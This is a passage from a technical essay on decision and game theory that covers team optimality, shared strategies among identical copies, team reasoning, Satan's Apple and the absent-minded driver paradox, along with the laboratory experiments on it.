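| Second member adjusts | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| First member adjusts | 1.75 | 2.5 | −1.375 |
| Second member adjusts | 1.75 | 2.375 | about −1.344 |

Each further round shrinks both numbers' distances from their final values to a quarter of what they were. Those values are $x=5/3$ and $y=7/3$, where both best-choice equations hold and the payoff reaches its maximum of −4/3.

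Taking turns works because the payoff is smooth and concave. At the final point, the slope is zero in both the $x$ and $y$ directions. Because the payoff is smooth, the slope is then zero in every direction, including those that change both numbers together. A concave function never rises above its tangent plane, and here the tangent plane is flat, so no point is higher.

This argument requires the payoff to be both concave and smooth. Suppose two members each choose a number between 0 and 1, and both receive the smaller number. This payoff is concave but not smooth where the numbers are equal. If both choose 0, neither can raise the payoff alone, but they would each get 1 if both chose 1. In the left-right example, the payoff is smooth but not concave. If the agent goes right with probability $p$ at its first choice and $q$ at its second, its expected payoff is $\lambda pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which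 curves upwards when $p$ and $q$ rise together.

Radner proved in 1962 that person-by-person improvement is enough for team optimality in a class of teams whose members have different information. In Yüksel and Saldi's version, a member's rule is "stationary" if, given what that member knows, a small change in its action has no first-order effect on the expected payoff. If the payoff is concave and differentiable and some technical conditions hold, stationary rules are team-optimal. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes Radner's result as the first to connect stationarity with team optimality. One of Radner's technical conditions fails in some applications, and later work replaced it with weaker ones.

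Radner's theorem covers static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member knows. When an action does affect what a later member knows, it can also serve as a signal to that member, and a payoff that is concave in the actions need not be concave in the rules for choosing them. Yüksel and Saldi discuss ways to convert many such problems into static ones. The conversion moves the effect of actions on information into the payoff function, so the new payoff may not be concave even if the old one was.

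The theorem is most useful for agents that set quantities, such as how much to produce, and offers little help to agents choosing between separate actions, such as left and right. If no information set is visited more than once, expected utility is linear in each player's own probabilities. Such a function can be concave in all the probabilities together only if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each player. The concavity condition therefore holds in the umbrella problem, where the theorem isn't needed, and fails whenever the players' choices interact.

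### Teams whose members share one strategy

Many copies of one program all use the same strategy, so a designer can only change it for all of them at once. Emmons and colleagues study teams in which some members are interchangeable, so that swapping them doesn't change the payoff. They call a shared strategy a "local optimum" if no slight change, made by all the interchangeable members at once, would improve it. They prove that every local optimum is a Nash equilibrium, so testing small, shared changes is enough to rule out a gain from any change by one member alone, however large.

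The proof assumes, for contradiction, that one member could gain an amount $g$ by switching to some action. If all $n$ interchangeable members independently switch to that action with a small probability $\delta$, the chance that exactly one switches is about $n\delta$, so the expected gain from this case is about $n\delta g$. The chance that two or more switch is of order $\delta^2$, so when $\delta$ is small enough, any harm from those cases is smaller than the gain. The small shared change would therefore improve the strategy, which contradicts the assumption that no such change could.

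They illustrate the result with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. If each taxi goes to work with probability $p$, the expected payoff is $1+2p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$, where it equals 1.5. This is an equilibrium, because when one taxi tosses a fair coin, the expected payoff is 1.5 whatever the other does.

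However, the taxis would get 2 if one always went home and the other always went to work. The equilibrium at 1.5 is also fragile. If one taxi goes to work with probability 0.6, the other expects 1.6 from going home and 1.4 from going to work, so it now prefers to go home. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in a class of degenerate games, a locally optimal shared strategy withstands small joint changes that treat members differently if and only if it is deterministic.

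A deterministic shared strategy can be the best available even when members could do better by acting differently from one another. Emmons and colleagues give the example of ten robots that get a payoff of 1 if they all choose action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If every robot independently chooses *b* with probability 0.1 and *c* otherwise, exactly one chooses *b* only about 39% of the time, so they do much better by all choosing *a*.

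Emmons and colleagues tested how often fragile strategies occur by searching for the best shared strategy in computer-generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. They could not calculate the true optimum, so they used the best of twenty search attempts in each game. Between 36% and 60% of these strategies used randomisation, and were therefore fragile, in games with random payoffs, but none did in games built to reward identical actions.

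Agents that share a strategy can still act differently. If a designer writes one program for all the machines before knowing which role each will have, and every machine is equally likely to get each role, the choice of program is symmetric even when the roles are very different. The program can assign a different action to each role, as UDT1.1 does when it finds a mapping that assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2.

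The proof also requires members to randomise independently. In the 2008 blog post *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, Schwarz considers two perfect duplicates in a deterministic universe. Each gets 0 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 2, and 2 if they choose differently. As duplicates they are certain to choose alike, so option 2 seems better. But a player who is sure which option its duplicate has chosen would do better by choosing the other option.

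With independent randomness, the best shared strategy is to choose option 1 a third of the time, which has an expected payoff of 4/3. Neither player can improve on it alone. The duplicates can't use this strategy, because their coins would land the same way. Their best shared choice is therefore option 2, which is not an equilibrium. The earlier proof doesn't apply to them because it assumes that one player's action can change while the other's stays the same.

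### How the members come to play their parts

The equilibrium calculations do not explain why the members should arrive at the best equilibrium. The simplest answer is that the agent plans ahead. If it chooses "right both times" in advance and remembers the plan, it will get the larger prize even though it forgets what it has done. Nobody has to enforce the plan, since a member that expects the others to follow it gains nothing by departing from it.

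Lambert and colleagues treat full planning and the multiselves approach as opposite extremes. Under the multiselves approach, the agent forms expectations about its other decisions but controls only its immediate action. They acknowledge that some situations call for more control than this, and that the approach can fail to exclude an arguably unrealistic equilibrium.

A plan may also require more memory than the agent has. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a footballer chooses which way to shoot before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can shoot successfully only if the two choices match. To stop the goalkeeper from predicting her shot, she would like to toss one coin and use it for both choices, but she would have to remember the result. If she tosses a separate coin for each choice, the choices differ half the time.

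This difficulty arises because the footballer has an opponent. A team that faces only chance has no need to be unpredictable. Yüksel and Saldi prove that giving a static team a shared random signal, independent of the problem, doesn't improve its best result. If the team uses the signal to choose between strategies, its expected payoff is an average of their payoffs, which can't exceed the best of them.

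Members with no common past may share a convention even if they have no plan to remember. In the account that David Lewis made famous, people follow a convention because each expects the others to follow it, as when drivers keep to one side of the road. A convention can coordinate members who have never communicated, but a convention of going left both times is as stable as one of going right both times. Which one a team follows may depend on accidents of its history.

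Team reasoning doesn't depend on history. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories in which each member treats the choice as the group's, asking "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what the others will do?" The member finds the combination of actions that is best for the group and performs its own part. In the left-right problem, the best combination is right-right, so each member goes right. Making the members care more about one another would not achieve this, since they already have identical payoffs.

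Bacharach and Sugden differ over when it makes sense to reason this way. Bacharach thinks it depends on whether people see the problem as facing a group they belong to, and he allows for members who don't. Suppose that in the left-right problem each member reasons as part of the team with probability $\omega$ and otherwise goes left out of habit. A plan for the team reasoners to go right has an expected payoff of $\lambda\omega^2+(1-\omega)^2$, while a plan for everyone to go left has a payoff of 1. Going right is the better plan if $\omega$ is above $2/(\lambda+1)$. This threshold is 2/3 when $\lambda=2$ and 0.02 when $\lambda=99$.

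Sugden puts more weight on assurance, meaning that members should have reason to believe the others will also reason as a team. This meets the objection that a member who knows its partner will go left gains nothing by going right. Assurance is hard to get among strangers, but exact copies have it almost automatically, because any reasoning that convinces one will convince the other. They still need a common way to break ties, as the numbered-copies game showed.

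The philosopher Natalie Gold applies team reasoning to self-control. A person trying to give up smoking can ask what would be best for the self who wants a cigarette now, or what "we", the same person over time, should do. Identifying with the person over time gives the present self a reason to do its part in a plan to stop. Gold's problem is harder than the left-right one because the smoker's present and future selves may want different things, whereas selves that share one payoff only have to coordinate.

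### Coordination "off-stage"

Writers on updateless decision theory debated the same question in 2009. Nesov suggested thinking of one's instances at different times as separate decision makers who share an agenda, or global strategy. They coordinate "off-stage" and then carry out the strategy in whatever circumstances they meet. He admitted that how they coordinate "remains magic".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, objected that Dai's formulation was a significant improvement on Nesov's because it needed no off-stage coordination. He argued that such coordination requires an underlying theory and a privileged vantage point from which someone can arrange the agents' choices.

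Nesov replied that each instance does its own calculating, and that he had not meant that any calculation happens elsewhere. He understood the global strategy more as a way to define what the agent prefers than as a description of how it decides. An instance can usually only approximate that strategy, sometimes so roughly that it cannot find the best solution. By "magic" he had meant that it was unexplained how, and to what extent, different agents run the same algorithm.

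His reply removes the need for a privileged vantage point. In the numbered-copies game, each copy can calculate the same table from its own room. But the members must still evaluate complete strategies, which UDT1, Dai's formula at the time, didn't do. The formula Yudkowsky praised avoided off-stage coordination partly because it included no coordination.

### Which choices count as the same

The part that Nesov called magic causes a practical problem when a member reasons that its copy will do "the same" as it does. Suppose one taxi waits beside the passengers going home and the other beside the passengers going to work. If both taxis choose "home", they make the same trip and get 1. If both choose "the nearer group", they make different trips and get 2. The two descriptions of the situation differ only in how they name the actions.

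The identifiability problem is that an agent that relies on similarity can reach opposite conclusions depending on how the actions are named. Standard game theory treats games that differ only in those names as the same game, because renaming actions changes no equilibrium. The theorem about shared strategies also depends on the names, because applying it requires deciding which action of one player corresponds to which action of another. The best shared strategy is worth 1.5 when the actions are named "home" and "work", and 2 when they are named "near" and "far". Emmons and colleagues assume that interchangeable players have the same set of actions. They conjecture that their results extend to games with renamed actions but leave this for future work.

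For exact copies, the difficulty largely disappears once we specify what they can perceive. If each taxi can see which group is nearer, their shared program can use the strategy "go to the nearer group". If both taxis wait in the same place, the same group is nearer to both, so this strategy sends them to the same group.

Copies that can communicate can create a difference between themselves if they have independent sources of randomness. Each could toss a coin ten times and send the results to the other as a ten-digit binary number. The copy with the smaller number would go home and the other would go to work. There is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that the numbers would be equal. Without independent randomness, both would send the same number and still have no way to decide which of them should go home.

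The case is harder when programs are merely similar. Their choices might match when described as "home" and "work", or as "near" and "far", or not at all. The agent can find out which is true only by examining how the programs work. It can't tell from the payoffs, and deciding to optimise a whole strategy doesn't help, because it must first know which decision points its strategy governs.

### Satan's Apple

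Team reasoning assumes that the question "what should we do?" has a best answer, but it has none in a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute and halves the wait before each later piece, so he has offered them all within two minutes. Eating a piece gives her utility equal to its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10.

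Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, goes through her reasoning, assuming that her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choices about the others. If she will accept infinitely many other pieces, she will be expelled even if she refuses the first, and accepting it adds 1/2. If she will accept only finitely many others, accepting the first won't get her expelled, and it again adds 1/2. So she accepts it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have given her 0.

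If each offer has its own player, accepting every piece is an equilibrium, because a player who refuses only loses the value of one piece. It is also the only equilibrium, since under any other strategy some player who refuses a piece could gain by accepting it. In the left-right problem, two players acting together could escape the poor equilibrium, but here Eve stays in Eden only if infinitely many players change their choices together.

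They have no best strategy to adopt instead. Accepting the first $n$ pieces and refusing the rest is worth $1-1/2^n$, so accepting one more is always better. The payoff climbs towards 1 as $n$ grows, then drops to −9 when the number of pieces becomes infinite. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, see this kind of jump as the source of a family of puzzles. They observe that agents in these puzzles can be exploited in the same way as agents with circular preferences, though their own preferences have no obvious defect.

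Eve forgets nothing, her desires don't change, and nobody predicts her choices. In a finite problem, those conditions would let her work backwards to the best plan. She can't do that here because there is no last offer to start from.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, accept that rational choices can lead to such disasters. They reject any special norm that condemns a sequence of choices when each choice in it is rational. They argue that decision makers face particular decisions at particular times, so a norm for whole sequences could not motivate anyone. Eve lacks the ability to bind herself irrevocably to a future course of action. If she had it, she could commit to a finite number of pieces.

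Meacham says "binding" could mean either an extra option that takes Eve directly to the result of a chosen plan or the willpower to carry out the plan one offer at a time. He argues that only the extra option helps an agent that follows standard decision theory, because an agent that used willpower to carry out a plan contrary to the theory would no longer be following it. He also rejects the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if only agents unable to bind themselves suffer it. He thinks this principle resembles an earlier one about agents who can't randomise and is problematic for similar reasons.

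In a similar puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, a single member of the team has more power. Each evening in the afterlife, God offers Donald two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. Every deal looks worthwhile, so he always accepts and stays in Hell forever. But if Donald foresees that he will accept every later offer, he does better to refuse the present one and collect the days he has already earned. He can therefore get out of Hell with a single refusal, whereas Eve would only lose a piece of apple by refusing once.

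A team of Eves could settle for a plan that is good enough, such as accepting only the first ten pieces, which is worth 1,023/1,024. But the player offered the eleventh piece could add 1/2,048 by accepting it, and every later player could also gain by accepting. In a finite problem, no member has a reason to depart from the best plan. Here, infinitely many members have a reason to depart from any plan that keeps Eve in Eden, so her team needs members who will turn down a certain gain because the team decided to stop.

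## The absent-minded driver

Unlike Eve, who always knows which piece of apple Satan is offering her, the driver in the best-known example of absentmindedness can't tell his choices apart, though he has at most two. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine him in a bar late at night, planning his journey home. To get home he must leave the motorway at the second exit, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he drives past both exits he can't turn back, and he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. He knows in advance that the exits look alike and that, on reaching one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

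He would like to drive past the first exit and leave at the second, but he can't follow that plan. If he doesn't randomise, his only strategies are always leaving, which gets him 0, and always driving on, which gets him 1.

### The best plan

Suppose he drives on with probability $p$ at any exit he reaches, randomising afresh each time. He gets home if he drives past the first exit and leaves at the second, which has probability $p(1-p)$. He ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$. His ex ante expected utility is

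$$U(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin gets him 1.25. Randomising helps because the coin may land differently at the two exits, which gives him a chance of doing what no deterministic strategy allows.

The slope of $U$ has one part for each exit:

$$U'(p)=(4-3p)-3p.$$

At the first exit, leaving gives him 0, while driving on gives him an average of $4-3p$, since he gets 4 with probability $1-p$ and 1 with probability $p$. At the second exit, which he reaches with probability $p$, driving on lowers his payoff by 3 because he gets the motel instead of home. At $p=2/3$, the gain from driving on at the first exit and the expected loss from driving on at the second are both 2, so they cancel. Much of the disagreement about the driver is about how often he should count the loss at the second exit.

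### A change of mind on the road

If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to drive on at every exit, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that this plan takes him past both, so he is equally likely to be at either. Leaving then has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is more than 1, so he wants to leave. But if his plan is to leave, he would have left at the first exit, so he must be there now and should drive on. That returns him to his original plan, and the same reasoning again favours leaving.

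Randomising removes the circle but not the conflict. Over many trips with $p=2/3$, the driver reaches the first exit every time and the second on two trips in three. Three visits in five are therefore to the first exit, so Piccione and Rubinstein give him a belief of 0.6 that he is there. Suppose he now considers driving on with a new probability $r$, at this exit and at any later one. He expects

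$$0.6\,(4r-3r^2)+0.4\,(4-3r).$$

Keeping to $r=2/3$ gives 1.6, but the best choice is $r=1/3$, which gives 1.8. So he wants to change his plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

The new plan doesn't satisfy him either. If he drives on only a third of the time, three in four of his visits to an exit are to the first one, and with that belief he prefers $r=1/2$. If he adopts 1/2 and updates his belief to match, he prefers 5/12. The revisions converge to 4/9, the only plan he doesn't want to change when he reasons this way. Piccione and Rubinstein call it the only time-consistent strategy. Its ex ante expected utility is 32/27, or about 1.19, so a driver who kept revising until he was satisfied would end up worse off than one who kept his original plan.

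The driver arrives at 4/9 by counting his choice at the second exit twice. At the first exit, he credits himself with changing what he will do at the second, and at the second exit he credits himself with the same change again. Weighting these effects by how often he visits each exit, he calculates the slope of his expected payoff as $(4-3p)-3p-3p = 4-9p$, which is zero at $p = 4/9$.

### Controlling only the present choice

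Several game theorists replied in the same journal issue in 1997. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agree that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) quote the two premises on which this analysis depends. First, at an exit, the driver can determine only what he does there, not what he does at the other exit. Second, he knows that whatever reasoning he follows at one exit, he must also follow at the other.

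So the driver holds $p$ fixed at the other exit and compares driving on with leaving at this one. His belief in being at the first exit is $1/(1+p)$. Driving on there is worth $4-3p$ more than leaving, and driving on at the second exit is worth 3 less. The expected gain from driving on is therefore

$$\frac{(4-3p)-3p}{1+p}=\frac{4-6p}{1+p}.$$

Apart from the positive denominator, this is the slope of the ex ante expected utility. If $p$ is below 2/3, he gains by driving on, and if it is above 2/3, he gains by leaving. At 2/3 both actions are worth 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already made this calculation in their original paper, where they call it the modified multiself approach. A strategy that passes the test is called "action-optimal", and the best strategy judged from the bar is called "planning-optimal".

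This result depends on how the driver forms his belief about which exit he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that divides the probability of each possible trip equally among the exits on that trip. When $p=2/3$, a driver who follows this rule believes he is at the first exit with probability 2/3 instead of 0.6. Driving on is then worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he wants to abandon the best plan. The stable value of $p$ rises to about 0.74, which has an ex ante expected utility of 1.316. Whether single choices agree with the best plan thus depends on weighting exits by how often he visits them, and a general theorem confirms this for other problems.

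The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa reached 2/3 by replacing the driver with two agents who share his payoff and each decide at most once. Chance determines which agent acts at the first exit, and neither knows whether he is first. If one drives on with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, their expected payoff is $2p+2q-3pq$. Each agent is indifferent between exiting and driving on when the other drives on with probability 2/3, so it is an equilibrium for both to drive on with that probability. It is the only equilibrium in which both use the same probability.

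However, Gilboa's game has other equilibria, in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. They act in the right order half the time, so their average payoff is 2. The driver can't match this because he can't give himself two different strategies. Piccione and Rubinstein use this discrepancy to argue against Gilboa's claim that his game is the correct description of the problem. They doubt that anyone on a motorway would think of himself as two selves, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's strategy as given.

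In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein sort the responses by whether the driver has a planning stage and whether he controls his later choices. Gilboa's driver has no planning stage and controls only his present choice. Aumann and his colleagues let the driver plan in the bar, but on the road he too controls only his present choice. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern lets the driver replan the whole trip, but assumes he does so only at the first exit, where the calculation is the same as in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who confirms his plan has no reason to conclude that he is at the first exit. The economist Bart Lipman describes a driver who expects his new strategy to govern both this exit and any later one, which again gives 4/9.

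### When a choice reaches further

Battigalli gives a reason for denying the agent control over later choices. In his example, an agent receives 2 and then sees which of two outcomes chance has produced. She can stop and keep the 2, or go on and stake it on naming the outcome, which she will have forgotten by then. A correct answer is worth 5 after the first outcome and 6 after the second. Her best plan, worth 4 on average, is to stop after the first outcome but go on after the second and name the second.

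When she sees the first outcome, she may be tempted to go on and name it, which would pay 5 instead of 2. But she will then have to answer in a situation she expected under her plan, so she will assume that she has followed the plan, name the second outcome and get nothing. Battigalli therefore lets an agent who reconsiders change only her present action and her choices in situations that her original plan would never reach. He proves that every optimal strategy passes this test.

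Piccione and Rubinstein reply that an agent who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still be able to tell it to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a long report but remember its conclusion. Whether a present decision affects later ones therefore depends on the facts of the case, and can't be determined from a diagram of information sets.

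They build this kind of reach into a new version of the driver problem. Each time the driver comes to an exit, a program works out the rational strategy. He can type Y to follow it, or N to replace the program with one that drives on with some fixed probability at this exit and any later one. Suppose the original program outputs a 2/3 probability of driving on, the replacement uses 1/3, and the driver believes that he would have typed Y at any earlier exit. Typing N then raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. This conflicts with their intuition that a rational driver would type Y whatever the fixed probability was. Only a program that outputs 4/9 would never give him a reason to type N.

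A driver who always typed N would do badly, because he would type it at the first exit, and driving on with probability 1/3 throughout is worth only 1. Yet never typing N isn't the best plan either. Suppose he types it with probability $n$ each time he has the choice. If he types N at the first exit, he can expect 1. If he types Y, he reaches the second exit with probability 2/3, and there Y is worth 2 and N is worth 3. His ex ante expected utility is

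$$n+(1-n)\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\,(2+n),$$

which is highest at $n=1/4$, where it equals 1.375. This is slightly better than the 4/3 he gets by always typing Y. If the driver really can change his later behaviour from the road, that ability is part of the problem, and the plan he makes in the bar should include it. The original driver has no such ability.

### Acting without asking where he is

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), a LessWrong post that shares its title with Aumann and colleagues' paper, Dai asks why they didn't recommend a simpler approach, in which the driver remembers the best plan or works it out again at each exit, then carries it out. The driver would not need a probability of being at the first exit. According to Dai, updateless decision theory amounts to this approach in problems like this one.

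Dai writes the journey as a world program that calls the driver's program at the first exit with a random string as input. If the driver continues, the world program calls the driver's program again at the second exit with another random string. The driver's program computes the average payoff over all pairs of strings, which is highest if it exits on a third of the possible inputs.

Dai presents this as a solution in UDT1, which picks one output at a time. But the two exits supply different strings, so an output for one string doesn't determine what the driver does on the other. A program that looks for the right share of inputs on which to leave is already choosing a mapping from inputs to outputs. This search is easier than the one in the numbered-copies game because the strings are independent, so the driver can leave on any third of them at the first exit and any third at the second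 with the same odds.

Dai lists several drawbacks of action-optimality, including its greater complexity. If the driver can't randomise, no strategy is action-optimal, because a driver who always drives on would gain by leaving and one who always leaves would gain by driving on. Comparing whole strategies still gives an answer, which is to drive on and take the motel. This version also matters to Piccione and Rubinstein, who see no reason to assume that a rational agent must have a randomising device and think the example seems most paradoxical without one.

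A commenter on Dai's post says that the updateless solution works but is unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit. The driver may well need that probability for other purposes, such as deciding whether to accept a bet.

### An argument for 0.53

A driver who takes his location seriously might also think that his choice settles what he does at both exits, the earlier as well as the later. This combination leads to a probability of about 0.53. The argument has four premises:

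1. There are two relevant moments, and at each of them the driver may be on a trip that ends in the disastrous area, at home or at the motel. This makes six possibilities.
2. Before he takes account of being at an exit, he divides each trip's probability equally between the two moments.
3. Finding himself at an exit rules out one possibility, that it is the later moment and he has already left at the first exit. He updates on this by conditionalisation.
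4. He then chooses the $p$ with the highest expected payoff, on the assumption that the same $p$ applies at both exits.

The excluded possibility had probability $(1-p)/2$, which leaves $(1+p)/2$. After updating, the driver expects to get home with probability $2p(1-p)/(1+p)$ and to reach the motel with probability $2p^2/(1+p)$. His expected payoff is

$$\frac{8p-6p^2}{1+p},$$

which is highest at $p=\sqrt{7/3}-1$, or about 0.53. He then expects 1.67, compared with 1.60 at $p=2/3$. A defender of this answer can accept that 2/3 is best for a driver who has to fix his strategy in the bar. On this view, the driver changes his mind on the road because he has learned something there, so he is not being inconsistent.

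The defence of the updating rule is that a driver who breaks it can be led into a Dutch strategy, a set of bets that he accepts one by one although together they are certain to lose him money. Suppose he drives on with probability 0.53 and, at an exit, still gives himself a 0.53 chance of getting past the first exit on this trip. A bookmaker offers him one bet in the bar and another at every exit he reaches:

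| | He leaves at the first exit | He gets past the first exit |
|---|---|---|
| Bet in the bar | −5 | +5 |
| Bet at each exit | +4 | −3, twice |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

By his own probabilities, the bet in the bar is worth about 0.28 and each bet on the road about 0.31, so he accepts them all and loses 1 whatever happens. If he updates as the argument requires, his probability of getting past the first exit rises to 0.69. Each bet on the road is then worth −0.83 to him, so he declines it. In general, he is safe from every scheme of this form if and only if he doubles his odds of getting past the first exit when he finds himself at an exit.

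This is a sound argument about the driver's beliefs, but it does little to support using 0.53 when he drives. The odds can double for any value of $p$. A driver who follows the original plan of 2/3 and, at an exit, gives himself a 0.8 chance of getting past the first one is just as safe against the bets. The case for 0.53 therefore depends on the fourth premise, which the bets don't test.

The bets even count against that premise. The driver judges each bet on its own, on the grounds that he controls only the bet in front of him, yet when he chooses $p$ he assumes that he controls both exits. Suppose he treats bets as he treats driving, so that accepting at one exit means accepting at every exit. With a probability of 0.53 in the bar and 0.69 on the road, he accepts these:

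| | He leaves at the first exit | He gets past the first exit |
|---|---|---|
| Bet in the bar | +7 | −5 |
| Bet at each exit | −8 | +2, twice |
| Total | −1 | −1 |

The bet in the bar is worth about 0.67 to him. On the road, he expects about 0.29 (0.69 × 4 − 0.31 × 8) from a rule of accepting at every exit. He loses 1 for certain, through the same reasoning that gave him 0.53.

A commenter on Dai's post, pengvado, derived 0.53 from the same formula and rejected it. He thought the formula was right for bets offered separately at every exit, but wrong for choosing how to drive. A trip past both exits includes two decisions but only one payoff, which the formula counts at each decision.

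*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry 1997) gives an example in which counting every visit is correct. A passenger who can't tell two exits apart sits in a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each. At the start, her probability of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At an exit it is 1/3, although she was certain all along that she would reach one. Suppose she can buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. Buying it at the start has an expected loss of $5, and buying it at an exit has an expected gain of $3.33. If she buys a ticket at every exit she reaches, she makes $5 on average, because she always holds two tickets when she wins but often only one when she loses.

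The passenger's prize doubles when she passes two exits, but the driver's home is worth 4 however many exits he passes to get there. If he wants to choose $p$ for both exits at once, he can weight each trip once, whatever its length. Finding himself at an exit then doesn't change the probabilities of his destinations, and he chooses $p = 2/3$. He is also safe from the bookmaker if he judges his bets jointly in this way, because he then accepts bets only when accepting raises his expected total for the whole trip.

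Piccione and Rubinstein trace part of the difficulty to the theory of expected utility. In Leonard Savage's version, an agent is uncertain about states of the world that don't depend on what it does, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first. One can restore the independence by changing the story so that chance decides which exits the driver fails to notice. If he plans to leave, he gets home when he misses only the first exit, which has probability $a$, and ends up at the motel when he misses both, which has probability $b$. Planning to leave is therefore worth $4a+b$, and planning to drive on is worth 1. When he notices an exit, he learns only that he won't miss both. Both plans lead to the motel if he misses both, so ruling that out gives him no reason to change his mind. But this driver overlooks exits, whereas the original driver sees the first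 exit, decides to pass it and then forgets.

### Drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2000) argue in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab* that their field's standard methods can't induce absentmindedness, so they tested Gilboa's two-agent game instead. Deck and Sarangi (2006) describe the design in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*. Two people formed a team and received the same payoff as each other, wherever the journey ended. One was randomly assigned to decide at the first exit and the other at the second, but neither knew which exit was theirs or whether the other had already acted.

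The results depended on how the experimenters formed the teams. When they kept pairing people with new partners at random, behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which each drives on with probability 2/3. When the same partners played together repeatedly, one learned to leave and the other to drive on, which is the equilibrium worth 2. Strangers, like the driver, had no way to divide the roles.

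Deck and Sarangi object that a second person introduces motives the driver doesn't have. People may be reluctant to gamble with someone else's money, or may like to give a partner the chance to decide, which would make them leave less often. The experiment also fixes in advance what each choice controls, because no player can move for the partner. The results are evidence about how people play Gilboa's game, but not about whether a forgetful person should treat the motorway problem as that game.

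Deck and Sarangi tried to make people forget. They gave handheld computers to 54 students in busy places such as the student union. The computer showed a road map for five seconds, during which the student had to choose whether to stay on the road or leave, and also match a letter for a small payment. Each of 15 maps appeared twice during 30 rounds. The student's first answer for a map applied to its first exit, and the second answer applied to its second exit. In a later memory test, the students correctly identified an average of 7.53 of 14 maps as old or new, where guessing would give 7.

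These were the results for four of the maps, with the dollar payoffs in the order first exit, second exit, end of the road:

| Payoffs | Took first exit | Took second exit | Reached the end | First exits under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 65% | 14% | 22% | 33% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 77% | 12% | 12% | 25% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 36% | 20% | 43% | 0% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 64% | 18% | 18% | 0% |

The first map is the driver's problem with 1 added to every payoff. Most students left at the first exit and got the lowest payoff. In a final phase without time pressure, they made a single choice that applied to both exits. On the first map, 54% had left at the first exit earlier but then chose to stay, and only 24% ended up in the same place both times. Deck and Sarangi conclude that the paradox affected many of the students.

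The comparison exaggerates the inconsistency, because in the final phase a student had to do the same thing at both exits, whereas earlier the two answers could differ. A student who followed the best randomised plan for the first map would leave at the first exit a third of the time, but would choose to stay when offered only one choice for both exits. That student would look inconsistent without having changed any opinion. On the last map, staying was the best plan, and even a student who thought they were equally likely to be at either exit would expect only $3.50 from leaving, against $4 for staying to the end. Yet 64% took the first exit. Deck and Sarangi find this perplexing, and it suggests that some of the leaving on the other maps also had little to do with the driver's reasoning.

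### One choice or all of them

The rival answers differ in what the driver takes his choice to settle and in how he weights the possibilities. He can give a trip weight for every exit it passes, or give it the same weight however many exits it passes:

| What his choice settles | Weighting | Probability of driving on | Ex ante expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exit only | By exits passed | 2/3 | 1.333 |
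| This exit only | By trips | 0.74 | 1.316 |
| This exit and any later one | By exits passed | 4/9 | 1.185 |
| Both exits | By exits passed | 0.53 | 1.275 |
| Both exits | By trips | 2/3 | 1.333 |

Two of these combinations lead to the best plan, and both count the consequences of each choice once. A driver who controls one exit at a time needs a weight for each exit, because each is a separate occasion for choosing. A driver who chooses a rule for both exits has already included both choices in the value of the trip, so weighting the trip by its exits would count them again. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the driver controls both exits or only one. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning intuitive and neither universally valid, but they call commitment to the ex ante optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

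The two successful methods are not interchangeable as ways of finding a plan. A planning-optimal strategy is always action-optimal if the driver can randomise and each exit belongs to exactly one of his information sets. The second condition would fail, for example, for a driver who recognises the first exit but can't tell at the second which one he has reached. Board drops this condition in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and finds a case in which the best plan is not action-optimal. He also shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

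The guarantee fails in the other direction, even for the ordinary driver. With payoffs of 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the end of the road, his expected utility is $1-p+2p^2$, and the gain from driving on at an exit is proportional to $4p-1$. Three strategies pass the test: always leaving, driving on a quarter of the time, and always driving on. They are worth 1, 0.875 and 2, and the second is the worst strategy he could choose. A driver who always leaves will find at every exit that leaving is right, because he expects to leave at the next exit if he drives on now. To discover that always driving on is worth twice as much, he has to compare complete strategies.

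## Sleeping Beauty and the beliefs under which single choices fit the best strategy

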